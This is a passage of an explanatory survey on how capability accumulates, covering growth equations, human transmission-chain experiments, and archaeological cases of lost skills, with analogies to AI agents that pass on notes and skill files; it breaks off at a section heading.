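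The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes systems that improve themselves repeatedly from systems that can do so without bound. It cites a theoretical result by Zenil that models training on their own output need either a continuing signal from outside or a new way of building symbolic models to improve without bound. That result concerns changing weights, so it applies to frozen models only by analogy. But the source of new information matters for frozen models too, so an experiment that attributes a gain to an agent's own artifacts should control or record everything that enters from outside.

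### A growth equation

None of these arguments shows how fast a growing store would help. A simple equation separates the possibilities:

dA/dt = kAᵠ

Here A is capability on a scale with no maximum, dA/dt is its growth rate, and k sets the base rate. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing capability affects the growth rate. The table starts from A = 1, with k = 0.05 per week.

| φ | Week 10 | Week 19 | Week 40 | Week 100 |
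|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.41 | 1.70 | 2.24 | 3.32 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.18 | 4.00 | 12.25 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.59 | 7.39 | 148 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 20.0 | – | – |

When φ is negative, each gain makes the next one harder. When φ is zero, capability grows at a constant speed, as in Henrich's model above the threshold. When φ is positive, gains compound.

Compounding does not have to be explosive. With φ between 0 and 1, growth speeds up but the percentage gain per week falls. At φ = 1, capability doubles about every 14 weeks. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and with φ = 2 the equation gives infinite capability in week 20. Real growth would hit some practical limit first, such as the time a test takes to run. Mesoudi's model had such a limit, a minimum effort for copying and inventing.

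After ten weeks, the five cases are still fairly close together. A short experiment could easily confuse them.

The equation has no ceiling, but multiplying its right-hand side by (1 − A/M) adds one at M. With φ = 1, growth then speeds up until A reaches half of M and slows afterwards. So capability can compound and still have a ceiling, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue.

Capability can also plateau for reasons unrelated to the weights. Suppose a tenth of the store's value goes out of date in each period, and new work adds 1. Capability then settles at 10, like the apprentices' stock of tricks. If new work adds √A instead, so that φ = 0.5, it settles at 100. In both cases, maintaining the files better would raise the plateau without changing the model.

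### When a larger store takes longer to search

A bigger store may also slow the agent down. Suppose the store grows in proportion to A, and the effort of finding the right file grows with it:

dA/dt = kAᵠ / (1 + cA)

While the store is small, the search cost hardly matters. Once the store is large, the speed of growth is roughly proportional to A raised to the power φ − 1, so the search cost in effect reduces φ by one. With φ = 1, growth that would have been exponential settles to a constant speed. With φ = 0.5, growth slows down instead of speeding up. With φ = 2, growth becomes roughly exponential and no longer reaches infinity in a finite time.

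For example, let φ = 1, k = 0.05 and c = 0.1. When A is 1,000, capability would grow by 50 a week without a search cost, but by only about 0.5 a week with one. If a good index made the cost rise only with the logarithm of A, capability would grow by about 30 a week. Better organisation of the store could therefore turn steady accumulation into compounding.

### How to measure φ

The equation gives a straight line with slope φ when the logarithm of speed is plotted against the logarithm of capability. But watching one agent over time is a poor way to estimate φ, because if its owner buys more computing power every month, growth may speed up even if the store contributes nothing.

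A better experiment would save copies of the store at different stages and attach each one to the same frozen model. Each system would get the same budget, the same access to outside information and equally difficult new tasks. The researcher would then measure how much each system improved. If a system with ten times the capability gained ten times as much, φ would be 1. If it gained about 3.2 times as much, φ would be 0.5, and if it gained the same amount, φ would be zero. These values would include the effect of the resources spent on search.

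Whether capability appears to accumulate steadily or to compound can depend on the unit of measurement. Similarly, if the side of a square grows by one centimetre a week, its area grows by more each week. Researchers should therefore choose a meaningful unit in advance, such as the number of problems of a given difficulty that the agent solves per dollar. The number of files is not a suitable unit, because an agent can fill a library with useless ones.

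### A fixed model with four harnesses

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but do not run, an experiment to test their first assumption. The model would stay fixed while the harness gained one ability at a time. The agent would start with no tools, then add the ability to run tests, then to search the code, and finally to write its own tools and keep them for later rounds. Every harness would face the same tasks and complete every round, even after the agent had passed a task. These two conditions would remove both problems with the four-round test.

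The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks solved at least once in a given number of attempts. Coverage is a rough substitute for the set of reachable changes, which nobody can measure directly. A new ability that expanded that set would make coverage level off at a higher point, while one that only made the agent faster would let it solve the same tasks sooner.

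The hypothesis predicts a higher plateau when a harness extends what the model can reach, and that the plateau could rise during a run only for the agent that keeps its own tools. Equal coverage with all four harnesses would be evidence against it. So would gains that faded in the same way with every harness, as the amount of change did in work sessions by human programmers before AI tools.

The harness that lets the agent keep its own tools matters most for the question of accumulation. Researchers supply the ability to run tests and search code, so gains from those would show that a harness can extend what a model can do, but not that the model can do this on its own. A fair comparison would give every harness the same computing budget, because an agent that writes tools may use more compute. Even a clear success would leave the final ceiling untested, since a plateau that rises for a few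 rounds could still stop rising later. To estimate φ, researchers would also have to let the agent carry its tools to new tasks and compare its progress when it starts with tool stores of different sizes.

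## Laboratory experiments with people on copying, group size and connection

Psychologists have tested how much people improve at a task when they can start from what others left behind. Researchers assign participants to places in the sequence at random, so earlier and later participants have roughly the same ability on average. If later participants do better, the improvement must have come from what they saw, heard or read, much as a frozen model's improvement must come from the artifacts.

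### Chains and replacement groups

In a transmission chain, one person does a task, a second person sees the result and does the same task, and so on. Researchers call each person's turn a generation, although it may last only ten minutes. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used such chains in 1932 to study memory. His participants tried to reproduce material as accurately as they could, so the chains mainly showed how the material degraded. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Studying Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory*, point out that a study of improvement needs a task with a measurable goal and participants who know they are free not to copy.

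A replacement group has several members at once. At regular intervals the longest-serving member leaves and a newcomer joins, until nobody from the original group remains. Jacobs and Campbell used this method in 1961 to plant a false belief. In one version, two accomplices exaggerated the strength of a visual illusion in front of one real participant, and newcomers then replaced the accomplices one by one. The exaggeration persisted for several generations after the last accomplice left. But *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) reports that the estimates always returned in the end to those of people who had never met an accomplice. What people saw for themselves gradually displaced the tradition, much as a note can drift toward the model's prior.

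Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, adapted the method to measure improvement. Ten chains of ten people tried to make paper planes that flew as far as possible, and ten more chains built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. A new person joined every two and a half minutes, watched for five minutes and then built for five. People could talk to each other, and the finished objects stayed on display with their measurements.

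The first planes flew 2.27 metres on average and the tenth flew 7.15 metres. The towers grew from 33.5 to 53.3 centimetres, but this gain is less certain because their heights varied widely. Designs from the same chain also looked more alike than designs from different chains, which suggests that people were building on their predecessors' work. The difference was small. For planes, the average similarity on a seven-point scale was 3.34 within chains and 3.09 between them.

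### Learning from finished objects

In the first planes experiment, people could watch, ask questions and inspect finished planes, so any of these might have caused the improvement. Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution*, tested them separately and together. They divided 700 people into 70 groups and gave each group access to other people's actions, their finished planes, their teaching, or some combination. Groups improved with any one of these sources, even when they saw only the finished planes and their flight distances.

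This result counts against the view of Tomasello and colleagues that cultural accumulation depends on imitation and teaching. But Caldwell (2018), in *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture*, warns that it shows only that people can sometimes improve without imitation or teaching, not that these are unimportant for other tasks. For example, when Wasielewski had groups build weight-bearing devices from reed and clay, groups that could watch others at work improved, while those that saw only the finished devices did not.

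Part of the difference probably comes from how much an object shows about how it was made. In a 2017 experiment that Caldwell describes, people learned simple knots equally well from a finished knot, pictures of the steps or a teacher, but they learned complex knots much better from a teacher. The experiment covered only one step of transmission, so it measured how well people retained a skill and could not show improvement. For an AI agent, a script is like a paper plane because a reader can see from the code how it works, while an answer stored without its working is more like a complex knot.

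Objects can also spare learners from having to remember. Wilks, Rafetseder and colleagues at the University of Stirling tested this in *Cognitive Prerequisites for Cumulative Culture are Context-Dependent* (2021) with 154 children, nearly all aged three to six. In each round, a puppet and then the child searched for treasure in three sets of three chests. Each set held one treasure, and each searcher opened one chest per set. For some children, the chests the puppet had opened were left ajar, with their contents visible. For the others, the chests were shut again, so the child had to remember where the puppet had looked and what it had found.

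A child who used the information perfectly would repeat every success and switch chests after every failure. Guessing finds one treasure out of three on average, so a chain of perfect learners would average 1 treasure, then 2, then 2.5, then 2.75. Wilks and colleagues tested whether real children could sustain such a chain by checking whether the children beat the puppet when it had found one treasure and when it had found two.

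When the chests were left ajar, every age group beat the puppet on average, even the three-year-olds, though some of the margins were too small to be statistically reliable. When the chests were shut, no age group beat a puppet that had found two treasures. Wilks and colleagues infer that a chain of children could reach the maximum score by about the fourth or fifth child if the clues stayed visible, but not if the children had to remember them.

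They did not run such a chain, and the children with open chests may not have needed to watch the puppet. The children with shut chests also had to answer memory questions before each choice, which may have distracted them. Still, the result supports the idea that the same information can be enough for improvement when it stays in view but not when the learner has to remember it. An agent's files last, but they help in this way only if the harness puts the right ones in the model's context.

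### Passing on explanations

People can also improve an object without knowing why it works. In 2019, Derex and colleagues gave chains of five people a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster and could see the previous person's last two settings and the speeds they produced. The wheels got faster along each chain, but later people were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two new wheels would be faster.

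In other chains, each person also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked for the next person to read. The theories did not noticeably speed up progress. The wheel's speed depended both on how far the weights were from the centre and on how they were balanced, but most people's theories covered only one of these factors. Readers concentrated on that factor and explored the other less.

The notes that agents write could cause the same problem. A confident but partial explanation can keep the next reader from looking elsewhere, while a setting recorded with its measured speed is useful even if nobody can explain it.

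Written messages were far more useful in a 2021 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues. People played simple video games whose rules they had to discover. Each player had two lives per game, then wrote a message for the next player to read before starting. The messages described how the game worked, what to aim for, what to avoid and which strategies succeeded. In chains of eight players, later players got further and played more efficiently. The chains learned about as fast as people who played alone with unlimited lives.

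Changing the player after every two lives lowered performance only slightly. The loss was much smaller than in Liu's chains of AI agents, although the games and the limits on the notes were different. The results may differ from those of the wheel experiment because of what else the newcomers received. The wheel-builders had good settings to copy, so a theory could help only if it improved on what they could do with the settings alone. The players had only the message, and facts such as which objects were deadly were easy to discover and put into words.

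### Why experiments on group size disagree

In Henrich's formula, a larger population improves faster because its best member is further ahead. The experimental evidence for this is mixed.

In the best-known experiment supporting a group-size effect, Derex and colleagues (2013) had people design simple arrowheads and complex fishing nets on a computer. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students took part in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They could see how well others in their group had scored and choose one person's design to copy. Only the groups of 8 and 16 improved their arrowheads and kept up the quality of their nets. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse, which weakens the experiment's support for a group-size effect.

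In 2014, Muthukrishna and colleagues compared chains with one person per generation and chains with five. In one experiment, people used unfamiliar software to reproduce an image and wrote instructions for the next generation. Chains of five produced better images over time, partly because their instructions got better. In another, people passed on how to tie a difficult system of knots, and chains of five were more likely to preserve the skill. Learners in the larger chains could see the work of all five predecessors but mostly copied the most successful one.

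Caldwell and Millen got a different result with paper planes. They ran thirty chains of ten people, in which each person could learn from one, two or three predecessors. Flight distances rose reliably over the generations with one or two predecessors, but not with three. The difference between the conditions was too small to be reliable, so the experiment gave no sign that more predecessors helped, but it did not establish that they did harm.

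The design may also have put the largest groups at a disadvantage. To keep everyone's building time the same, a new person had to join these groups every 100 seconds, and the planes on display changed just as fast. Someone who had watched a plane take shape might see it removed soon after starting to build their own. Caldwell and Millen suspected that people did not have time to use everything they saw.

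Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) removed this problem in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. Their participants studied each plane from the previous generation for 90 seconds, however many there were, and then had five minutes to build. Another group worked alone, each person building eight planes and studying their own previous plane before each new attempt. The table gives the average change in flight distance from the first generation to the eighth.

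| Condition | Participants | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, eight attempts each | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One person per generation | 128 | +1.21 m |
| Two people per generation | 128 | +0.22 m |
| Four people per generation | 256 | −0.23 m |

Neither of the last two changes was statistically different from zero. Yet the larger groups had everything that Henrich's account says should help. Their planes varied more, and their best plane in the first generation was better. In every condition, people also copied a plane more closely if it had flown further, so they knew which planes were good.

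Copying became less accurate as the number of planes rose, according to similarity ratings that Fay and colleagues collected for photographs of successive generations. They suggest that four planes, each with its own folds and distance, were too much to keep in mind. The larger groups also made planes with more folds, perhaps because people mixed features of several designs. The experiment could not distinguish this explanation from limited memory.

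In Henrich's equation, each learner can copy the best person without added difficulty. In Fay and colleagues' experiment, the copying loss seems to have grown with the number of people, which can cancel the advantage of having a better plane to copy. In the experiments of Derex and Muthukrishna, by contrast, people could concentrate on the most successful design and ignore the rest.

The kind of task matters too. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, chose a task where several people's work is easy to combine. Eighty students each had twelve minutes to do as much as they could of a 100-piece jigsaw without seeing the picture on the box. They started from scratch but could look at the previous generation's partly finished puzzles. Over four generations, the average number of connected pieces rose in chains with three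 people per generation but not in chains with one.

Kempe and Mesoudi propose that larger groups can help learners by giving them a better person to copy or more pieces to combine, depending on the task. Two half-finished jigsaws fit together, but a paper plane made from the front of one and the wings of another may fly worse than either original. Kempe and Mesoudi's experiment is evidence that having more pieces to combine helps, but it was small, with only five chains in each condition. They also cite an earlier study in which people who read two predecessors' recollections of a text preserved more of it than people who read one.

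This suggests that people running AI agents should not, by default, give each new agent everything that earlier agents wrote. If the guides are competing designs, a verifier should probably choose the best and show only that one. If they are lists of separate facts, such as the quirks of different accounting programs, merging them may be better. The comparison with people is limited because a model can keep far more text in its context than a person can hold in working memory, though it may still fail to use all of it.

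### Choosing whom to copy

Bill Thompson and colleagues tested the effect of choice on a much larger scale in 2022. They had 3,450 people, in 20 populations that each ran for 12 generations, work out how to put a hidden sequence of numbers in order. Some participants discovered efficient sorting methods that computer scientists already knew, but these methods were rare and hard to learn.

The complex methods survived in populations where people could choose whom to learn from. Without that choice, the methods often died out, and people settled on ones that were easier to pass on but less effective. A method that only a few people discover is likely to vanish if learners pick teachers at random, because most teachers will not know it. If learners choose teachers by their success, more of them try to learn the method, so it can survive even if many fail to master it.

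Without a verifier, an agent's library may likewise fill up with the entries that are easiest to write and follow, even if each one looks reasonable.

### Why partly separated groups can do better

In 2016, Derex and Boyd demonstrated that copying the best has a drawback. They had people in groups of equal size mix ingredients on a computer to develop a remedy. The best remedies combined products from two separate lines of improvement. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's discoveries, while in others people had only partial contact with the rest of the group.

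In the fully connected groups, people copied whoever was ahead, so the whole group soon followed one of the two lines of development and had little from the other to combine with it. The partly connected groups kept more variety, and some later combined the two lines to produce complex remedies that none of the fully connected groups found.

Too much separation can also hinder accumulation, because isolated groups cannot combine their discoveries. *Divide and conquer* describes a computer model in which, for a given population size, an intermediate degree of fragmentation produced the most accumulation. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, likewise conclude that limiting the flow of information can promote innovation. The best degree of separation depends on the task. If there is only one good line of improvement, keeping people apart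 mostly delays the spread of good ideas.

Limited contact may also help by leaving people less to take in at once. Fay and colleagues point to experiments in which groups developed new systems of communication and larger groups did better. Participants met in pairs, so each had to judge only one other person's signals at a time. This fits with the plane experiment, where people had to study up to four designs before building.

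A firm with a thousand agents could apply both ideas by letting several sets of guides develop separately and comparing them only occasionally. But the benefit may be smaller than for people, because the agents share the same weights.

### From ten generations to ten thousand years

These experiments are good at showing that a condition is enough for improvement, but much worse at showing that one is necessary. Caldwell explains that a chain may fail to improve because the task was too hard or the time too short, rather than because of what the researchers changed. Participants usually spend less than an hour on tasks that have to be simple enough to finish, while the technologies the experiments are meant to explain took many lifetimes to develop.

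Slow losses can also go unnoticed in short chains. If each generation retained 99% of a body of knowledge and added nothing, 90% would be left after ten generations and 37% after a hundred. The drop over ten generations would be hard to see in results as variable as those for paper planes.

The results also don't show that a chain can go beyond what one person could do. In Fay and colleagues' experiment, people who worked alone improved about as much as the chains with one person per generation. Fay and colleagues recommend caution with this comparison, because each person working alone built eight planes and everyone else built one. Tessler's chains roughly matched individuals with unlimited lives. For a frozen model, matching a learner who remembers everything would already be a substantial gain, but human technology has gone much further than one such learner could.

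The experiments provide even less evidence about compounding. Caldwell and Millen's main statistical test measured whether scores tended to rise from one generation to the next, so it would give a positive result whether the gains were speeding up or slowing down. Many of the tasks also have a maximum, such as 100 jigsaw pieces or three treasures, so gains must eventually shrink. A better paper plane also does not help anyone fold the next one faster. The improving instructions in Muthukrishna's image task come closest to compounding because they made learning easier, but the target image stayed the same.

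In all of these experiments, the researchers also chose the goal. Derex notes recent proposals that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, meaning it keeps producing new and more varied things. A participant told to make a paper plane fly further can't decide that a glider or an engine is worth inventing instead.

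## The archaeological and historical record of lost skills

Laboratory transmission chains run for about ten generations, too few to reveal slow losses. Archaeologists and historians can follow hundreds of generations of people who chose their own goals and depended on their tools to survive. But nobody randomly assigned those people to large or small groups, and much of what they made has rotted.

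### Tasmania before and after the sea rose

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot across the land bridge from mainland Australia. Rising seas flooded the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The Tasmanians then lived apart from everyone else until Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century.

Henrich reports that the Europeans found a toolkit of about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians on the other side of the strait had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

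How much of this gap was a loss depends on what the Tasmanians had before they were cut off. The clearest evidence concerns bone tools, which their ancestors made at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. People probably used some of these tools to make warm clothing, so they may have stopped making that too.

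Fishing seems to have stopped too. Fish bones are common in deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago but absent after about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians refused in disgust when Europeans offered them fish. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich objects that seal bones still appear in the later deposits that lack fish bones.

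Boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers left no such record, and Henrich says only that the Tasmanians had probably lost them or never developed them. The difference matters little for his model, in which a group too small to keep a skill is also too small to develop it, but it matters for counting how many skills were lost.

Henrich argues that the Tasmanians lost skills because the sea separated them from a much larger pool of learners and halved their land. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 people at European contact, which he notes may be low. Leaving out children and assuming men and women did different work gives about 1,000 learners for each skill. His model predicts that a shrinking pool will lose hard skills while easy ones keep improving, and Tasmanian stone tools did become finer. But nobody has measured how hard any of the lost skills were to copy, so the figure of 1,000 cannot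 confirm the model.

### Other explanations for Tasmania

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up things that were no longer worth the effort. On this view, seals and seabirds were better food than fish, and grease was better protection than clothing in a cold, wet climate.

Henrich responds by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived even further from the equator and also hunted seals. The Fuegians had fishing nets, bows, harpoons and sewn capes, and their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it unlikely that a cold coast alone made such tools useless, but the two places differed in many other ways.

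The anthropologist Dwight Read made a different criticism in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006). He argued that Tasmanian groups were isolated from one another, which would mean they never formed a single pool of learners. Henrich replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006) that hunting with dogs had spread rapidly across the island and that stone from one quarry was found along the western and northern coasts. This is good evidence that people met, but not that they taught each other difficult crafts.

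The most damaging criticism concerns the bone tools. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that bone points are the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make: someone broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still made baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were harder to make. If a small population loses its hardest skills first, Tasmanians should have lost these skills before they stopped making bone points.

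The two sides even disagree about the canoes. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich describes rafts so crude that women swam alongside to pull them. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, but noted that a bone tool has to be judged as part of the set of skills it belonged to. An easily made awl might disappear because people had forgotten how to sew. This is plausible, but showing it would require evidence of the lost clothing.

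Tasmania therefore provides good evidence that an isolated people can go more than 3,000 years without a technology their ancestors had, but much weaker evidence that population size was the reason.

### Kayaks and canoes

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a more recent case. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the oldest and most knowledgeable members of this small, isolated group. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, or pronged fishing spears. In the early 1860s, Inuit from the Baffin Island area reached them and showed them how to make all three. The new kayaks resembled those of Baffin Island rather than those of west Greenland, which suggests that the Polar Inuit copied their visitors rather than reviving a half-remembered tradition.

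The date of the recovery is clearer than the date of the loss. John Ross, who led the first European expedition to meet the group, reported in 1818 that they had no boats, so they may have lost the kayak before the epidemic. Either way, they went decades without kayaks and regained them soon after meeting people who could make them.

If an epidemic was responsible, the mechanism differed from the gradual decline in Henrich's model. However faithfully people copy a skill, an epidemic can eliminate it suddenly by killing everyone who knows it before they teach anyone else. A firm that keeps its agents' only skill library on one disk runs the same risk, and keeping a second copy on another disk removes that risk.

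Henrich also cites losses in the Pacific that the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described in 1912. The people of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by Rivers's time they had only flimsy bamboo craft. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands had also lost their canoes but had slowly begun to make them again. Neither place lacked raw materials. Henrich accepts that Rivers's evidence is too thin to favour any one explanation.

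### Ten societies in Oceania

Individual cases cannot separate the effect of population size from the effects of whatever else made a place unusual. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) therefore compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Earlier tests had used groups on continents and lacked data on how much contact those groups had with their neighbours.

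Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tools and the parts in each. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16.

| Society | People | Contact with others | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 |
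| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau (Fiji) | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

The correlation between population and the number of kinds of tool is about 0.8 when both are on logarithmic scales. The correlation between population and the average number of parts per tool is about 0.7. On average, a society with ten times as many people had a little less than twice as many kinds of tool. Hawaii is an extreme case, but without it the correlation with the number of kinds of tool is still about 0.7.

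Contact also seems to have helped. Four of the five societies with high contact had more kinds of tools than their population alone would predict, and four of the five with low contact had fewer. This fits the idea that the number of people who share information matters more than the number who live on an island.

Ten societies is still a very small sample. Larger populations may also have lived on islands with more kinds of food to catch, or had more specialists. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) disputes that these data support Henrich's model at all.

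### Evidence for risk and mobility

Other researchers think danger makes people build better tools. If a failed hunt means hunger, a more elaborate and reliable trap is worth the extra work. Mobility may have the opposite effect, because people who move frequently must carry what they own.

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Two found that larger populations had more complex toolkits: Kline and Boyd's, and a study of 45 small-scale societies that farmed or herded. The other six found no effect of population. Four of these linked complexity only to measures of environmental risk, one linked it to both risk and mobility, and one favoured a change in ecological and demographic conditions as the explanation.

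In *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, Read and Andersson (2020) go further and say that all the data on hunter-gatherers support the risk explanation. Vaesen and colleagues are more cautious. They note that some studies found no effect of risk either, and suspect that there are several causes.

### The dispute over population size

Henrich and colleagues replied that most of the six studies with negative results had measured the wrong population. The models concern everyone who shares information, but the studies counted only the people in each local community. Several treated neighbouring Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although these groups intermarried and held rituals together. Counting tools in individual American cities would be a similar mistake, because people in a small city can use tools invented in a large one.

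The population figures were also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues compared the main source's figures for 15 Californian and neighbouring groups with those in an older survey, and the two agreed on only one group. For another, the figures were 360 and 3,900. Random errors of this size can hide a real correlation. Several of the six studies also used much of the same data, so they were not independent tests. Henrich and colleagues say that one of the six contained no empirical test.

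These are strong reasons to discount the negative results, but they don't make those results evidence for the theory. If researchers can set a population's boundaries after seeing its tools, no result can refute the theory. A fair test would need a measure of contact chosen in advance, which Kline and Boyd tried to provide.

The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mainly from their parents, which would limit the copying of the best that Henrich describes. Henrich and colleagues read the same literature differently. Among the Aka of central Africa, people say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men also learn from great elephant hunters, and healers learn from prestigious shamans. People may copy a parent first and look elsewhere only when someone is clearly better. They are more likely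 to meet such a person in a larger population.

Vaesen and colleagues argue that people whose skill declines need not switch to a simpler tool. If a population's nets used to catch 100 fish a day and now catch 90, its members could practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues reply that some tools fail altogether when one part is missing. A bow, for example, doesn't work if people forget how to make the bowstring. Each argument fits some technologies. Both can apply to software, where slightly worse instructions may still be useful but a program with one missing file may not run.

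Specialization could also explain the positive results. Larger societies can support full-time potters and smiths, who become skilled because they practise more, and neither positive study controlled for this. Henrich and colleagues answer that specialization is partly a result of accumulated knowledge, and that specialist skills are easily lost when few people have them. In the ancient Levant, a few potters working for the elite used a wheel technique that was more efficient than making pots by hand. The technique disappeared in the fifth millennium BCE and again in the third, when upheavals ended the elite's support, and it lasted only after many more potters had learned it.

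Henrich and colleagues also accuse their critics of ignoring evidence from languages, cities and laboratories. Polynesian languages with more speakers gained words faster and lost them more slowly, and larger cities produce more patents. But modern cities differ from hunter-gatherer bands in so many ways that the patent data are weak evidence about prehistoric tools. The laboratory results are also more mixed than Henrich and colleagues suggest, especially since the later paper-plane experiment by Fay and colleagues.

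The criticism makes it hard to treat population size as a general explanation of prehistoric technology. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that a skill is at risk of being lost when few people know it and no outsider can reteach it.

### What written records leave out

None of the people in these cases could look up how their ancestors had made a kayak or a net. A durable record can preserve a skill after everyone who had it has died, but only if someone can learn to practice the skill from the record.

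People can sometimes begin to recover a lost skill from a surviving object. Henrich and colleagues describe a sophisticated Tongan weaving technique that impressed Captain Cook's expedition. It disappeared after European contact, and weavers later began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum. The anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women who were learning the technique and used their results to estimate the copying loss and scatter in Henrich's model. The women's skill levels followed a Gumbel distribution, as Henrich had assumed. The estimates suggested that the technique could plausibly be lost again if the instructors were not skilled enough.

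Written instructions can fail even when the people who wrote them are still alive. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had developed. No laboratory succeeded from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had contact with someone who had already built one, and advice from a go-between who had not was insufficient. The papers left out some important details. For example, certain electrical leads had to be very short, which builders could not tell from a circuit diagram.

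Collins interviewed people at only a few laboratories, all working on one difficult device soon after its invention. Later builders had better instructions. His study therefore shows that expert readers could not learn the skill from the texts they had, but it does not show that text can never convey such a skill.

In other cases, the writers do not know what they are leaving out. In the 2000s, the United States needed to make more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and that almost all the staff with the relevant expertise had left. Engineers rebuilt the process from the surviving records, but the product was not right. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, modern purification was removing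 an impurity that the original process had depended on. More careful note-taking in the 1980s might not have helped, because nobody then knew that the impurity mattered.

An agent's skill file can have the same gap. It may describe every command the agent ran but omit which version of a program was installed. Two runs of the same frozen model share whatever is in the weights, so the writer can leave out more general knowledge than one laboratory can when writing for another. But what the first run learned while working still has to reach the second through the file. Saving a working program with its test and software environment avoids part of the problem, just as receiving a working laser would have saved the British laboratories from building one.

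### Three million years of stone tools

The longest record of accumulation comes from stone tools, which survive when wood and skin do not. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the distinct steps in 62 ways of making stone tools, from 57 sites. For comparison, tasks that need no accumulated knowledge, such as tool use by apes and stone-flaking by untrained people, took up to six steps.

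Ancient toolmaking stayed within that range until about 1.8 million years ago. Over the next 1.2 million years, toolmaking methods took at most seven steps, only slightly above the range. After about 600,000 years ago, some methods took as many as 18 steps. Paige and Perreault conclude that by then people were relying on knowledge built up over generations.

Their baseline serves the same purpose as testing an agent without its artifacts, because it shows what is possible without accumulated knowledge.

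Several species made these tools, and their brains grew considerably over the period. The late rise that looks like compounding may therefore partly reflect changes in the toolmakers, which are comparable to changes in an AI system's weights. Counting steps also misses improvements that made a method simpler, and 62 examples spread over 3.3 million years cannot show how often a technique disappeared and came back.

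### Why the rates do not carry over to software

At Rocky Cape, the number of bone tools per stone tool fell to a fifth of its earlier level over 3,000 years. If a generation lasted 25 years, that is an average decline of about 1.3% per generation. This rate doesn't measure how faithfully people passed on the skill, because it depends on how many tools they discarded at one site. They may have made fewer bone tools because they needed fewer, not because they had forgotten how.

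Even an accurate rate of human forgetting would be of little use for understanding AI agents. A human generation includes years of practice and many chances to ask questions, while an agent may have only one file to read before it starts work. A skill recorded in that file could last for a million runs if the firm keeps old versions, but could otherwise be lost the first time an agent overwrites it.

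The conditions under which people lost skills apply to AI systems better than the rates at which they lost them. The historical cases suggest checking how many usable copies of a skill exist, whether a new agent can perform it from the record alone, and where the agent could relearn it if the record failed. A firm can test whether the record is sufficient by giving it to a new agent before deleting the history it came from.

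## Experiments on what AI agents lose when they pass on notes

A researcher can give one AI agent its predecessor's note and another the predecessor's complete history, then put both in the same situation, which would be hard to arrange with people. Liu ran more than 25,000 games to measure how much of what an agent learns never reaches its successors, and to find the step where it is lost.

### Worlds with hidden rules

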